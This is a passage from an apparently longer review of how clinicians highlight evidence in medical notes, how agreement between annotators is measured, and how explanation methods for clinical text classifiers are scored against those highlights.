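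South and colleagues revised their guidelines over several pilot tests but still concluded that the physicians had developed their own definitions, which may have changed during the work. They had not designed the study to measure any such change. They could have measured it by giving each physician a few notes at the beginning and the same notes again at the end.

### All the evidence or only enough

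Coders normally stop once they have enough evidence for a code. The hospital coders in MDACE did this and marked about 1.2 phrases per code. The professional-fee coders were instructed to find all the evidence, and marked 3.4 phrases per code. The two groups also worked with different codes and notes, so the instruction may not explain the whole difference.

Marking everything is slow. The professional-fee pair, which did this, finished 52 charts over the two-month project, while the hospital pair finished 302. The professional-fee pair still produced more highlights. If the two pairs worked similar hours, complete annotation took more time per chart but less per highlight, presumably because most of the effort went into reading.

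If annotators looked for all the evidence, an unmarked word is one they did not consider evidence, but if they stopped early, it may be excellent evidence that they never reached. An explanation method that picks the second mention of "pneumonia" would then lose credit merely because the coder had marked the first. Complete annotation is better for judging explanations, but it is hard to achieve. Cheng and colleagues say that, in hospital stays with many notes, even the professional-fee coders may have marked most but not all of the evidence.

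In Metzner and colleagues' study, the specialists' highlights covered about 4% of a report on average. A classifier trained on reports with the highlighted passages removed was 90.0% accurate on complete reports, the same as one trained on complete reports. The specialists had marked good evidence, but the rest of the report contained enough for the classifier to learn the task.

### Words or phrases

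Highlights vary in length between studies. Mohseni and Ragan asked for highlighted words, MDACE's highlights average two tokens, and Metzner and colleagues' average almost 14 words. In *Identifying stigmatizing and positive/preferred language in obstetric clinical notes*, annotators marked passages of one to three sentences.

Short highlights can lose meaning. Some MDACE coders marked only "effusions" where Cheng and colleagues considered "bilateral pleural effusions" (fluid around both lungs) correct. South and colleagues' notes contained checklists with entries such as "[X] Diarrhea", where the word means little without the box. Long highlights can include irrelevant words. Highlighting "Chest X-ray shows consolidation in the right lower lobe" also marks "shows", "in" and "the", so an explanation method could get credit for ranking "the" highly. A reasonable rule is to mark the shortest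 phrase that would still mean the same on its own, which in the X-ray example would be "consolidation".

The software can prevent annotators from following such a rule. MDACE's annotation tool could not join two separate pieces of text into one highlight, so some highlights include the irrelevant words between the pieces and others leave out a piece.

### One pass or several

South and colleagues' physicians marked a phrase and immediately recorded its attributes, such as whether it was negated, whether it was ambiguous and whether it was sufficient by itself to infer the disease. They judged "Crohn's" sufficient, but not "steroids". Judging sufficiency is close to distinguishing a complete giveaway from a strong indication. The physicians considered 77% of the diagnoses and 82% of the medications sufficient, but none of the symptoms.

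They agreed much better on the phrases than on most of the attributes. The F-measure for phrases, which is 1 if both people mark the same phrases and 0 if they have none in common, was 0.72. It was 0.83 for diagnoses and 0.61 for signs and symptoms. For the attributes, South and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. Kappa was 0.67 for negation but only 0.34 for granularity, the attribute that includes the judgement about sufficiency, and 0.08 for ambiguity.

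These results raise a concern about the three-mark scheme and are a reason to annotate in two passes. Annotators would first mark every phrase that is evidence for or against the class and resolve their disagreements about which phrases to include. They would then grade the agreed list. Any remaining disagreement would be about the grades, and annotators could compare similar phrases side by side instead of relying on their memory of earlier grades.

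A second pass takes time. South and colleagues report 28 hours for 1,046 annotations, or about 96 seconds each. They also report an average of 50 seconds per annotation, which would fit if the 28 hours are both physicians' time combined. Either way, a few thousand highlights take weeks of physicians' working time.

### Settling disputes

Suppose one physician highlights "consolidation in the right lower lobe" and "pneumonia" in the invented note, while another highlights "fever", "productive cough" and "consolidation". The researcher can keep everything that either physician marked (the union) or only what both marked (the intersection). South and colleagues kept phrases that only one physician had found, chose the shorter version where two highlights overlapped, and adopted the senior physician's view on the attributes.

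Now suppose an explanation method ranks "pneumonia", "fever" and "consolidation" highest:

| Rule | Words in the final highlights | Top three words that are highlighted | Share of the highlighted words found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union | 10 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 10 |
| Intersection | 1 ("consolidation") | 1 of 3 | 1 of 1 |
| South and colleagues' rule | 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 |

The same explanation looks more precise but less complete when compared with the union of clinicians' highlights than with their intersection. Scores from two collections with different rules for combining highlights are therefore hard to compare.

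The third option is to reach consensus through discussion. The annotators of the obstetric notes talked through every disagreement, if necessary with the whole research team. Discussion can correct plain errors, which no mechanical rule can, but it is slow, and the more senior or more stubborn person may win. The result can also be close to a union of the annotators' highlights. Cheng and colleagues describe many cases in which one coder found evidence that the other had not, and both agreed to include it.

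Disagreements between physicians may need different treatment depending on their cause. Taking the union of their highlights is right if one physician overlooked "fever", but it overrides a considered judgement if that physician saw the word and decided it was too common to count. Somebody has to ask the physicians which happened, because only they can say.

A project can also leave disagreements between annotators unresolved. For a companion set of photographs, Mohseni and Ragan had ten people outline the important part of each picture, then overlaid the outlines and weighted each point by how many people had included it. The same method works for words, but two physicians can produce only three levels of weight, for words marked by both, by one or by neither. Whatever the rule, a project should keep each annotator's original highlights, because they are needed to calculate the human ceiling,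 which is the score one clinician's highlights get when judged against another's.

### Reasons in the physician's own words

Physicians can also write down their reasons instead of highlighting. *An Annotated Corpus of Textual Explanations for Clinical Decision Support* (Roller, Burchardt and colleagues, 2022) presents Ex4CDS, a German collection of such explanations. Eight physicians read the records of kidney-transplant patients, with up to 30 minutes for each patient. They estimated the risk of rejection, loss of the transplant and infection within 90 days, and justified each estimate in a few words or sentences. They wrote 720 justifications, averaging about 19 tokens each.

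Two physicians then tagged the factors in these texts, including whether each one raised or lowered the risk. Their agreement on the tags for medical terms was 0.825 on the F-measure. This doesn't measure whether two physicians would give the same reasons for the same patient, because both tagged a text that someone else had written. They were also correcting tags suggested by software, so some of their agreement may come from leaving the same suggestions unchanged.

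Free-text justifications can include evidence both for and against an outcome. Where the estimated risk was at most 25%, the average justification contained 1.9 factors that lowered the risk and 1.0 that raised it. Where it was above 75%, the average justification contained 3.6 factors that raised the risk and only 0.1 that lowered it. Physicians who are sure of a bad outcome apparently see little need to mention the evidence against it, so an annotation project that wants opposite-class indications should ask for them explicitly.

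Free-text reasons are hard to connect to specific passages in the record. One physician gave a risk score of 90 and wrote only that the risk resulted from the patient's history. Others mentioned a "good general condition", which sums up many findings. Highlights can be compared with attribution scores word by word, but somebody would have to find the passages behind a phrase like that before making the same comparison. Free text is more useful for learning what kinds of reasons physicians give than for scoring an explanation method.

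Half of the justifications come from a second round, in which the physicians first saw a model's risk score and the features that had influenced it most. No physician assessed the same patient in both rounds, so if the reasons differ between rounds, the difference could be due to the model's explanation, the patient or the physician.

### Rating a model's choices instead

In all of these approaches, the clinician finds the evidence. A researcher can instead show the clinician passages chosen by a model and ask whether they are good evidence. For each of 100 predicted codes, Mullenbach and colleagues showed a physician four snippets, one from each of four methods, without naming the methods. Each snippet consisted of the method's top four words and five words on either side. The physician could also mark a snippet as highly informative, and did so for 13 to 22 snippets per method.

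Rating snippets takes less work than highlighting, mainly because there is less to read. Four snippets have at most 56 words in total, while the discharge summaries that Mullenbach and colleagues used for training averaged almost 1,500 tokens. But the physician sees only the text that the methods selected. If all four methods select "antibiotics for pneumonia", the physician will approve all four snippets, and the ratings won't show that every method missed "consolidation".

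Kim and colleagues ran a much larger study, with 3,813 predicted codes and a snippet from each of two methods for every code. They hid the methods' names and shuffled the order. Two people without coding experience rated all the snippets, as did a team of six certified coders. The lay raters accepted 80% of the first method's snippets and 57% of the second's, while the certified coders accepted 62% and 9%, respectively.

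The large gap for the second method suggests that a snippet full of medical terms looks convincing to someone who cannot tell whether the terms are the right ones. Asking people to rate snippets may therefore lead them to agree, at least if they are not experts. Kim and colleagues also included only codes that both methods' models had predicted, which probably made the snippets better than they would be for an average code.

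Stremmel and colleagues included random passages to check whether clinicians would approve whatever they were shown. Two clinicians each rated 1,200 passages, a third of them random, without knowing where the passages came from. Both called less than 3% of the random passages informative, compared with 18% to 19% of those from the best method, and the kappa for agreement between them was 0.78. The clinicians did not approve everything, but random passages are easy to reject. A stricter test would include passages about a related but different disease, which look relevant but are not.

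Ratings are also hard to reuse. The 99 expert-judged examples in *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* are Mullenbach and colleagues' ratings, minus one that was impossible to trace to a single document. The paper's new explanation method chose snippets that the physician had not necessarily seen, and the record of which method had produced which snippet was gone, so the researchers needed a classifier to stand in for the physician.

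That classifier was right 67% of the time, compared with 58% for one that always predicted rejection, since the physician had accepted 42% of the snippets. The new method scored 65 out of 99 and the next best 48, but allowing for the classifier's uncertainty gave overlapping ranges of 39 to 59 for the new method and 34 to 52 for the next best. With highlights, the researchers could have compared the new method's words directly with the physician's.

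Mohseni and Ragan make the same argument for collecting highlights before anyone has seen an explanation. These highlights do not depend on a particular method, so they can also be used to evaluate future methods, and an explanation cannot influence the annotator. They also describe a compromise where people edit a model's explanation by deleting bad words and adding missing ones. This can reveal missed evidence, but the annotator still starts from the model's explanation. For a project with a limited budget, it seems better to have clinicians highlight a small set of notes first and then rate snippets from a larger set.

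### Sharing the highlights

Mohseni and Ragan could put their benchmark online because the newsgroup posts were already public. Clinicians' highlights are harder to share because they contain text from confidential notes. Cheng and colleagues mention several earlier collections of coding evidence that were never made public, so other researchers can't use them or check the annotators' work.

MDACE gets around this by leaving out the text. For each highlight, it contains only the billing code and the positions in the note where the highlight starts and ends. Researchers who have permission to use MIMIC run a script that combines these positions with their own copy of the notes. The method is simple and respects the licence, but if a researcher cleans the text first, for instance by deleting extra spaces, every later highlight in the note may land on the wrong words.

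Access rules also influence whose notes clinicians annotate. Stremmel et al. had more than six million private charts, but took the passages for their clinical review from MIMIC. Mullenbach et al., Kim et al. and Cheng et al. also used MIMIC. All four projects therefore depend on notes written between 2001 and 2012 about intensive-care patients at a single hospital in Boston.

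## How far do clinicians agree on what to highlight?

Two clinicians who highlight the same note rarely mark exactly the same words. Researchers can measure agreement in several ways, and the same pair of annotators may have excellent agreement on one measure and mediocre agreement on another.

### Measuring agreement on one note

Suppose clinicians A and B each highlight a note of 200 words. A marks 20 words, B marks 15, and 10 words are in both sets:

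| | B marked the word | B did not |
|---|---|---|
| **A marked the word** | $a = 10$ | $b = 10$ |
| **A did not** | $c = 5$ | $d = 175$ |

Raw agreement is the share of all $N$ words that both clinicians treated the same way:

$$\text{raw agreement} = \frac{a+d}{N} = \frac{10+175}{200} = 92.5\%$$

Raw agreement is high mainly because 175 of the 185 agreements are words that neither clinician marked, and most of those are words like "the" that nobody would mark. If A and B had marked completely different words, raw agreement would still be 82.5%.

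Cohen's kappa corrects for chance. It compares raw agreement, $p_o$, with the agreement $p_e$ that the clinicians would reach if each marked words at random at their own rate. A marks 10% of the words and B marks 7.5%, so by chance they would both mark a word 0.75% of the time and both skip it 83.25% of the time. That makes $p_e$ 0.84:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.925 - 0.84}{1 - 0.84} = 0.53$$

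A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

Fleiss' kappa uses the same formula for three or more annotators. Its $p_o$ is the average raw agreement over all pairs of annotators, and its $p_e$ assumes that everyone marks at the same rate. If $p$ is the share of marks among all the annotators' decisions, $p_e = p^2 + (1-p)^2$. Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

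$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed share of disagreements, and $D_e$ is the share expected if all the annotators' decisions were pooled and reassigned at random. Alpha also works when some annotators have skipped some notes. In the example, $D_o$ is 0.075 and $D_e$ is 0.160, so alpha is 0.53. Fleiss' kappa is also 0.53. The coefficients differ more when one annotator marks far more than the other.

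Two further measures ignore the words that neither clinician marked:

$$F_1 = \frac{2a}{2a+b+c} = \frac{20}{35} = 0.57 \qquad\qquad \text{Jaccard} = \frac{a}{a+b+c} = \frac{10}{25} = 0.40$$

F1 is the F-measure that South and colleagues used for their physicians' phrases. A researcher can calculate it by treating A's highlights as the answer key. B's precision is the share of B's words that A also marked (10 of 15), B's recall is the share of A's words that B also marked (10 of 20), and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. Using B's highlights as the key gives the same F1. Jaccard overlap is the number of words both marked divided by the number either marked. It equals $F_1/(2-F_1)$, so it adds no information to F1. But it is lower than F1 unless agreement is perfect or zero, so a reader who compares one study's Jaccard with another's F1 will misjudge them.

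Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, show how unmarked items inflate raw agreement. Raw agreement is a weighted average of F1 and the equivalent score for unmarked words. In the example, F1 is 0.57 and the score for unmarked words is 0.96. The second score gets 91% of the weight because 91% of the two clinicians' decisions were to leave a word unmarked.

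### Why kappa approaches F1 in long notes

Kappa does use the unmarked words, but their influence fades as the note gets longer. Written in terms of the four counts, it is

$$\kappa = \frac{2(ad-bc)}{(b+c)N + 2(ad-bc)}$$

If $d$ is very large and the other counts stay the same, $N$ is almost equal to $d$ and the product $bc$ is negligible. Dividing the numerator and denominator by $d$ then gives $2a/(b+c+2a)$, which is F1. The table shows the results for the same highlights in notes of different lengths.

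| Words in the note | Words neither marked | Raw agreement | Kappa | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 15 | 62.5% | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| 200 | 175 | 92.5% | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| 2,000 | 1,975 | 99.3% | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Carpentier, Combescure and colleagues (2017) derived this limit for radiology in *Kappa statistic to measure agreement beyond chance in free-response assessments*. Two radiologists had listed every lesion they found in whole-body scans of 84 children. Both reported 173 of the lesions, and only one reported each of the other 76. Nobody can say how many places had no lesion. Assuming 17 possible sites per child gives a kappa of 0.789, 95 sites give 0.815, and an unlimited number gives 0.820, so the exact number of sites hardly matters once it is large.

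The same difficulty arises when researchers count highlighted phrases instead of words, because there is no list of the phrases that clinicians could have marked but didn't. Hripcsak and Rothschild suggested in 2005 that medical researchers use F1 in such cases. *BAIT* (2026), a collection of news articles with highlighted triggers of cognitive bias, follows their reasoning. Its annotators reached an average kappa of 0.53 on whether an article contained a given kind of trigger, and an F1 of 0.50 on which words to highlight.

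F1's weakness is that it does not correct for chance agreement. Two people marking 20 and 15 words at random would share 1.5 words on average in the 200-word note, for an F1 of about 0.09. In the 40-word note they would share 7.5 words and reach about 0.43, so 0.57 would be only a modest improvement over chance. *Better to be in agreement than in bad company* treats an F1 of 0.5 as neutral and proposes rescaling it to $2F_1 - 1$. This would turn 0.57 into 0.14, which seems too harsh for long clinical notes, where chance agreement is close to zero.

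### Where to mark and which mark to give

With three kinds of mark, clinicians can disagree about whether to mark "productive cough", or about whether "consolidation" is strong or conclusive evidence. These disagreements need different remedies, so it helps to measure them separately. The easiest way is to calculate F1 twice, first ignoring the kind of mark and then counting a shared word only if the kind also matches. If A and B chose the same kind for 8 of their 10 shared words, F1 falls from 0.57 to 0.46.

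In *ClaimPT* (2026), a collection of Portuguese news articles, annotators disagreed mainly about where the claims were. F1 between annotators was only 0.50 for finding the claims in an article. When two annotators had marked the same claim, F1 was between 0.76 and 0.93 for its wording, source and date, but only 0.44 for its subject. South and colleagues' physicians, by contrast, agreed better on which phrases to mark than on whether a phrase was sufficient evidence by itself.

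Some disagreements about the kind of mark are also worse than others. Mistaking a strong indication for a giveaway is a smaller error than mistaking an opposite-class indication for a giveaway, but ordinary kappa counts both as one disagreement. Weighted kappa puts the categories in order and counts the steps between them:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\text{average observed distance}}{\text{average distance expected by chance}}$$

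Suppose two clinicians grade 40 phrases and agree on 30 of them. Each calls 8 phrases opposite-class indications, 17 strong indications and 15 giveaways. Ordinary kappa is 0.61, no matter how far apart their grades are on the other ten phrases. If all ten disagreements are between a strong indication and a giveaway, which are one step apart, weighted kappa is 0.68. If all ten are between an opposite-class indication and a giveaway, which are two steps apart, it is 0.37. Weighted kappa here counts each step equally, as *Information Extraction from Lumbar Spine MRI Radiology Reports Using GPT4* does for ordered grades of spinal findings.

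If annotators can't tell two neighbouring grades apart, researchers can merge them. People rating health websites for *Reliability and type of consumer health documents on the World Wide Web* could not distinguish "probably" reliable from "possibly" reliable. Merging the five grades into three raised kappa in all nine comparisons between raters, and the range rose from 0.11–0.32 to 0.22–0.59. They rated whole pages rather than highlights, but merging strong indications with giveaways would probably help in the same way, though the distinction between them would be lost.

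Weighted kappa also needs a list of phrases that both clinicians have graded. If they highlight freely, someone must first decide which highlights belong together. A might mark "consolidation in the right lower lobe" as one phrase, while B marks "consolidation" and "right lower lobe" separately. *The Unified and Holistic Method Gamma for Inter-annotator Agreement Measure and Alignment* argues that matching the highlights and scoring the agreement should be a single process. Its measure, gamma, assigns a penalty to each way of pairing A's highlights with B's, including those that leave some highlights unpaired. The penalty rises with differences in position and category. Gamma compares the lowest penalty with the one expected for randomly placed highlights, and a value of 1 again means perfect agreement.

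Gamma is undefined when one annotator marked nothing in a text, so *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) skipped such texts when calculating it. In a clinical project, this would exclude notes in which one physician found evidence and the other found none, which may be the most serious disagreements.

### What clinical studies have found

Clinicians who agree well on a text's class can still agree poorly on which words to highlight. In *Extracting seizure frequency from epilepsy clinic notes* (Xie, Gallagher and colleagues, 2022), seven clinicians and eight students or staff in epilepsy research annotated 1,000 paragraphs written by epilepsy specialists. Three people independently annotated each paragraph. They decided whether the patient had had recent seizures, and highlighted any text that gave the frequency of seizures or the date of the last one. Average kappa for the decision about recent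 seizures was 0.82. For the highlights, F1 was 0.79 counting only cases where two annotators' highlights overlapped, but 0.44 over all annotations.

So annotators who had found the same statement mostly agreed on where it began and ended. They disagreed more often because they had marked different statements, or because only one of them had marked anything. If a highlight with no counterpart counts as zero, the two figures imply that only about 56% of highlights had a counterpart. The task was also easier than looking for evidence of pneumonia, because a seizure frequency is a stated fact and the annotator does not have to judge what it implies.

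*Inter-rater agreement for the annotation of neurologic signs and symptoms* (Oommen, Howlett-Prieto and colleagues, 2023) reports much better agreement on spans. A senior neurologist, a medical student and a pre-medical student marked every sign and symptom in 15 clinical notes. The average kappa between them was 0.85 for the spans and 0.83 for the categories they assigned. But the categories described the form of a phrase, such as whether it had one word or two, not the strength of the evidence. The annotators could also skip diseases, negated findings and details such as "left" or "severe", which removed many chances to disagree.

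Oommen and colleagues' agreement score was also higher because they counted a line that both annotators had left empty as an agreement. The notes had 1,822 lines but only 482 signs and symptoms, so at least 1,340 lines contained nothing to mark. The threshold for "near perfect" agreement also varies between studies. Xie and colleagues follow a convention that sets it at a kappa above 0.81, while Oommen and colleagues reserve the description for values above 0.90.

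High agreement can also depend on which cases researchers leave out. In *Multilingual Evidence-Based Question-Answering for Stroke Discharge Summaries* (Lanz, Datseris and colleagues, 2026), clinicians filled in a form about each patient and highlighted the supporting text. Two annotators worked independently on the same ten summaries, and their answers agreed on 92.1% of the 443 questions that both completed. Another 139 questions, 24% of the total, had an answer from only one annotator because the two disagreed about whether the question was relevant. Counting those as disagreements lowers agreement to about 70%.

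Both figures concern questions and answers, not highlighted spans. Two annotators could highlight different sentences for the same answer. Each of the other summaries in the collection of almost 1,600 had only one clinician annotator, so nobody can calculate agreement on the highlights in those summaries.

The lowest figure comes from intensive care. Nagoor, Hederman and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical sentiment analysis of ICU notes*, asked five clinicians to read 300 notes from MIMIC. For each note, they judged whether the writer thought the patient was improving, deteriorating or neither, or gave no indication. Fleiss' kappa for these whole-note labels was only 0.19, even though all five clinicians were experienced hospital doctors. They all chose the same label for only 32 notes.

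The clinicians also extracted the text that had influenced them. Nagoor and colleagues compared these extracts using ROUGE, which scores shared wording from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.12 for the 32 notes with unanimous labels and almost the same, 0.11, for the 110 notes on which at least four clinicians agreed. Five clinicians could therefore reach the same conclusion about a patient while extracting largely different text.

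Low agreement on highlights is common outside medicine too. In *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020), crowd workers classified about 20,000 social media posts as hateful, offensive or normal, and highlighted the words that justified the first two labels. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an alpha of 0.42 for the labels and 0.49 for the highlights, with an average Jaccard overlap of 0.35. This overlap is equivalent to an F1 of about 0.52, somewhat above the 0.44 in the seizure study. But the highlights cover roughly a quarter of a post, so random marking would give an F1 of about 0.23. In the pathology reports that Metzner and colleagues studied, highlights covered about 4% of the text, so random marking would give about 0.04.

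Agreement on labels is easy to confuse with agreement on highlights. Mathew and colleagues report an alpha of 0.46 when describing their class labels, and compare it with agreement in other hate speech datasets, most of which have no highlights. *Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) lists the same 0.46 as the agreement on highlights.

### Why clinicians mark different words

Some disagreements are only about where a highlight should end. In *The GDN-CC Dataset* (2026), annotators divided contributions to a citizen consultation into arguments. F1 was 0.72 when matching spans had to share at least half of each other's text, and 0.42 when they had to be identical. A shortest-phrase rule in the guidelines can remove much of this variation, and a score that accepts partial overlap can discount most of the rest.

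Researchers can go further and convert highlights to whole sentences, but coarser units can hide real disagreements. In the radiology example, agreement was higher on whether a child had any lesion (kappa 0.92) than on individual lesions (kappa 0.82).

Repeated mentions can make two clinicians appear to disagree completely. If a discharge summary contains "pneumonia" in the first paragraph and again in the last, one clinician may mark the first mention and the other the second. Their F1 is then zero, although they chose the same evidence. Telling clinicians to mark every mention solves this, as does software that treats identical phrases as equivalent. Synonyms are harder to handle. For example, two of MDACE's coders marked "asystole" and "cardiac arrest" for the same code. Repeats don't seem to explain the result in intensive care, because ROUGE counts matching words wherever they occur.

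Precision and recall show a difference in thoroughness more clearly than F1 does. Suppose B marks only five words, all of them among A's 20. F1 is 0.40, which looks like serious disagreement, but B's precision is 100% and only recall is low, at 25%. B has either stopped early or set a higher bar for evidence. Guidelines can specify whether to mark all the evidence or only enough to support the label, and how weak a phrase can be and still count. They can't prevent lapses of attention late in a long note, so a second annotator is still useful. Xie and colleagues recommend two or three annotators per note for this reason.

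It is less clear how much training helps. *X-MuTeST* (2026), a collection of hateful posts in several languages, reports that agreement on highlighted words rose after additional guidance sessions. But its annotators re-annotated the same dataset, so the gain doesn't show how they would have done on new posts. Oommen and colleagues used new notes in each of three rounds, and the annotators discussed their disagreements after each one, but agreement did not improve significantly. Oommen and colleagues suspect a ceiling at a kappa of 0.8 to 0.9, though a small improvement would have been hard to detect with five notes per round and high agreement from the start.

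Clinicians from different specialties highlight different text partly because they read for different purposes. Nagoor and colleagues' group included a respiratory consultant as well as intensive-care doctors, and they list differences in background and focus among the likely causes of the low agreement, though they did not test these causes separately. Xie and colleagues found no difference in correctness between clinicians and non-clinicians, but that may only mean that anyone familiar with epilepsy can find a seizure frequency. Their answer key also came mostly from majority votes that included the same annotators.

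Guidelines can narrow the gap between physicians and coders by stating a purpose, such as "mark what a coder would need to support this code". Physicians can follow that instruction, but their highlights then no longer show what they themselves consider important. Researchers who want to know what both groups think should report agreement within each group and between them.

The remaining differences reflect real clinical disagreement. Two physicians who have read the same guidelines and the same note may still differ on whether a productive cough is good evidence of pneumonia in a 72-year-old. Such differences begin before anyone writes a note. In earlier research cited by Oommen and colleagues, kappa ranged from 0.40 to 0.70 when trained neurologists examined patients for signs such as weakness or loss of sensation. Clinicians disagree less on clear cases. In the intensive-care study, the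 best-matched pairs of annotators had correlations of 0.48 to 0.66 on notes written shortly before a patient's death, and 0.32 to 0.39 on the other groups of notes.

Guidelines can hide this kind of disagreement but can't resolve it. With a rule that a cough never counts, for instance, kappa would rise because the physicians were following the rule, even if one of them thought it was wrong.

Having each physician highlight some notes twice, several weeks apart, can help estimate how much disagreement reflects different views rather than inconsistency. Vanbelle and colleagues distinguish an observer's agreement with themselves from agreement between observers. If physician A's two attempts match with an F1 of 0.60, an F1 of 0.57 between physicians A and B is mostly ordinary inconsistency. If A's attempts match at 0.90, the same 0.57 probably means that A and B hold different views about the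 evidence.

### What low agreement does to a benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed collection of notes and highlights for comparing explanation methods. Low agreement limits the score that a method can reasonably reach, since even another clinician would not match the highlights closely. It can also change which method wins. Suppose A highlights "fever", "productive cough" and "consolidation" in the pneumonia note, and B highlights "consolidation" and "pneumonia". One explanation method selects "consolidation" and "pneumonia", and another selects "consolidation" and "fever":

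| Method's selection | F1 against A | F1 against B |
|---|---|---|
| "consolidation", "pneumonia" | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| "consolidation", "fever" | 0.67 | 0.50 |

Adding notes helps if the clinicians' differences are random, because chance matches and mismatches tend to cancel out. It doesn't help if one clinician always prefers to highlight findings and another always prefers the stated diagnosis. A benchmark with one annotator would then consistently favour methods that share that annotator's preference, and readers couldn't detect this bias from the scores.

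When annotators disagree, the rule for merging their highlights affects training as well as scoring. Muscato and colleagues trained two versions of a hate speech classifier, one on the words that most annotators had marked and the other on an average of everyone's marks. The words that the two versions selected had a Jaccard overlap of 0.42.

A researcher should check how precisely agreement has been measured before drawing conclusions from a low score. Applying Carpentier and colleagues' formula to the 200-word example gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.37 to 0.75 for the F1 of 0.57. This interval is too narrow because the formula treats words as independent, while clinicians mark whole phrases. For such data, Carpentier and colleagues recommend a bootstrap, which recalculates the score on many random resamples of the notes. The interval could be very wide with ten summaries, as in the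 stroke study, or three charts, as in the practice round for MDACE.

Nagoor and colleagues used only the 110 notes with at least four matching votes on the label, discarding almost two thirds of the collection. The clinical language models they tested were right on 76% of the physicians' notes in this set, and on 82% of those with unanimous labels. The unanimous notes were probably easier for both the models and the clinicians. A benchmark of explanations that kept only notes with matching highlights would have the same bias towards easier notes, and would provide little evidence about the ambiguous notes on which a clinician is most likely to want an explanation.

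## How is an explanation scored against the highlights?

An explanation method gives every token a score, while a clinician only marks some of the words. To compare the two, a researcher has to convert them to the same units, decide which scores are high enough to count, and choose a measure of overlap.

### From tokens to words

Many classifiers split long or rare words into pieces, so "consolidation" might reach the model as "consol" and "idation". Suppose these pieces score 0.25 and 0.05, and "fever", a single piece, scores 0.20. Adding the pieces' scores gives "consolidation" 0.30, which ranks it above "fever", while averaging them gives 0.15, which ranks it below. Adding seems the better default for SHAP and Integrated Gradients, whose scores sum to a meaningful total. Averaging also puts long words, including many medical terms, at a disadvantage.

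The researcher can instead leave the scores unchanged and treat every piece of a highlighted word as highlighted. This is simpler, but it gives a method more credit for finding a long word than a short one.

Scoring also needs a rule for punctuation. In *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records*, Edin, Borgholt and colleagues (2024) found that 32% of the tokens in their MDACE test notes contained no letter or digit, compared with 6% of the tokens inside the coders' highlights. When they set the scores of all tokens without a letter or digit to zero, F1 rose from 0.37 to 0.40 for attention weights but stayed at 0.32 for a gradient-based method. Ignoring punctuation therefore helps some methods more than others, and it can hide a model's reliance on punctuation.

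### Deciding which words count as selected

The usual approach is to take the $k$ words with the highest scores. Mihaila sets $k$ to the average number of words people highlighted in the training data, which was 3 for film-review sentences and 9 for HateXplain posts. The procedure drops words with negative scores and breaks ties by choosing the earlier word.

An average $k$ suits clinical notes less well because the number of highlights varies so much between notes. If $k$ is 10 and the clinician marked only two words, precision can't exceed 0.20. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) includes a score that sets $k$ to the number of tokens highlighted in each document. This makes precision and recall equal, but it also gives the method the number of highlighted tokens, which would not be available in a hospital.

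Another option is to select every word that scores above a threshold. Cheng and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest F1 on a separate set of notes. The best threshold ranged from 0.05 to 0.32 depending on the method, so using a single threshold for all of them would have been unfair.

A threshold lets the number of selected words vary from note to note, but it can also select none. In Edin and colleagues' tests of a standard coding model, attention weights had an F1 of 0.37 and left 21% of explanations empty, while the gradient-based method had an F1 of 0.32 and left about 10% empty. A coder who regularly gets blank explanations might reasonably prefer the gradient-based method despite its lower F1.

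### Measures of overlap

Most researchers use three measures that DeYoung and colleagues brought together in ERASER: token F1, span-overlap F1 and the area under the precision-recall curve. *EvalxNLP* (2025), a toolkit for comparing explanation methods, includes all three.

Token F1 is the measure from the comparison of clinicians A and B, with the explanation in B's place. A marked 20 words in a note of 200. Suppose a method's top 10 words include 6 of them:

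$$\text{precision} = \frac{6}{10} = 0.60 \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{6}{20} = 0.30 \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.60 \times 0.30}{0.60 + 0.30} = 0.40$$

Even if A had marked all 10 of the words the method selected, recall would be only 0.50 and F1 would be 0.67, because A marked 20 words and the method could select only 10.

Span-overlap F1 compares phrases instead of single words. For each selected phrase, the researcher divides the number of words it shares with a highlight by the number of words in either to get the intersection over union (IOU). The phrase counts as a match if the IOU is above 0.5. Precision is then the share of selected phrases that match, and recall is the share of highlights that have a match. DeYoung and colleagues preferred this to exact matching because one extra word prevents an exact match but usually doesn't change the meaning.

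The rule can still give odd results. Suppose a physician highlighted "consolidation in the right lower lobe". An explanation that selects "the right lower lobe" shares four of the six words, so its IOU is 0.67 and it counts as a match. An explanation that selects only "consolidation" has an IOU of 0.17 and does not count as a match, even though "consolidation" is the only word that is evidence of pneumonia.

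The 0.5 threshold is a convention, and changing it can change the score a lot. In *From Documents to Spans* (2026), the hit rate of one medical coding system was 74.5% when any overlap with a coder's highlight counted, and 54.2% when the IOU had to exceed 0.5. Edin and colleagues avoid the threshold by separately reporting the share of highlights in which the method found at least one token and how much of those highlights it covered. This seems sensible for clinical use, since a reader directed to "consolidation" will see the rest of the line anyway.

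The area under the precision-recall curve, or AUPRC, uses the whole ranking and needs no cut-off. The researcher goes down the list of words from the highest score and calculates precision and recall at each step. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) gives the formula

$$\text{AUPRC} = \sum_{n} (R_n - R_{n-1})\,P_n$$

where $P_n$ and $R_n$ are precision and recall after step $n$. Only steps that reach a highlighted word add anything, because recall doesn't change at the others. Suppose a clinician marked three words and a method ranks them first, third and sixth. Precision at those steps is 1/1, 2/3 and 3/6, and recall rises by a third each time, so AUPRC is (1 + 0.67 + 0.50) / 3 = 0.72.

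AUPRC avoids an arbitrary choice of $k$, but it also gives credit for highlighted words far down the list, where no clinician would look. It can also give a very different comparison of two models than F1 does. Muscato and colleagues trained one version of a hate speech classifier on the words most annotators had marked, and another on the words at least one annotator had marked. Token F1 was similar for the two versions, at 0.50 and 0.53, but AUPRC was 0.75 for the first and 0.24 for the second.

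### The random baseline and the human ceiling

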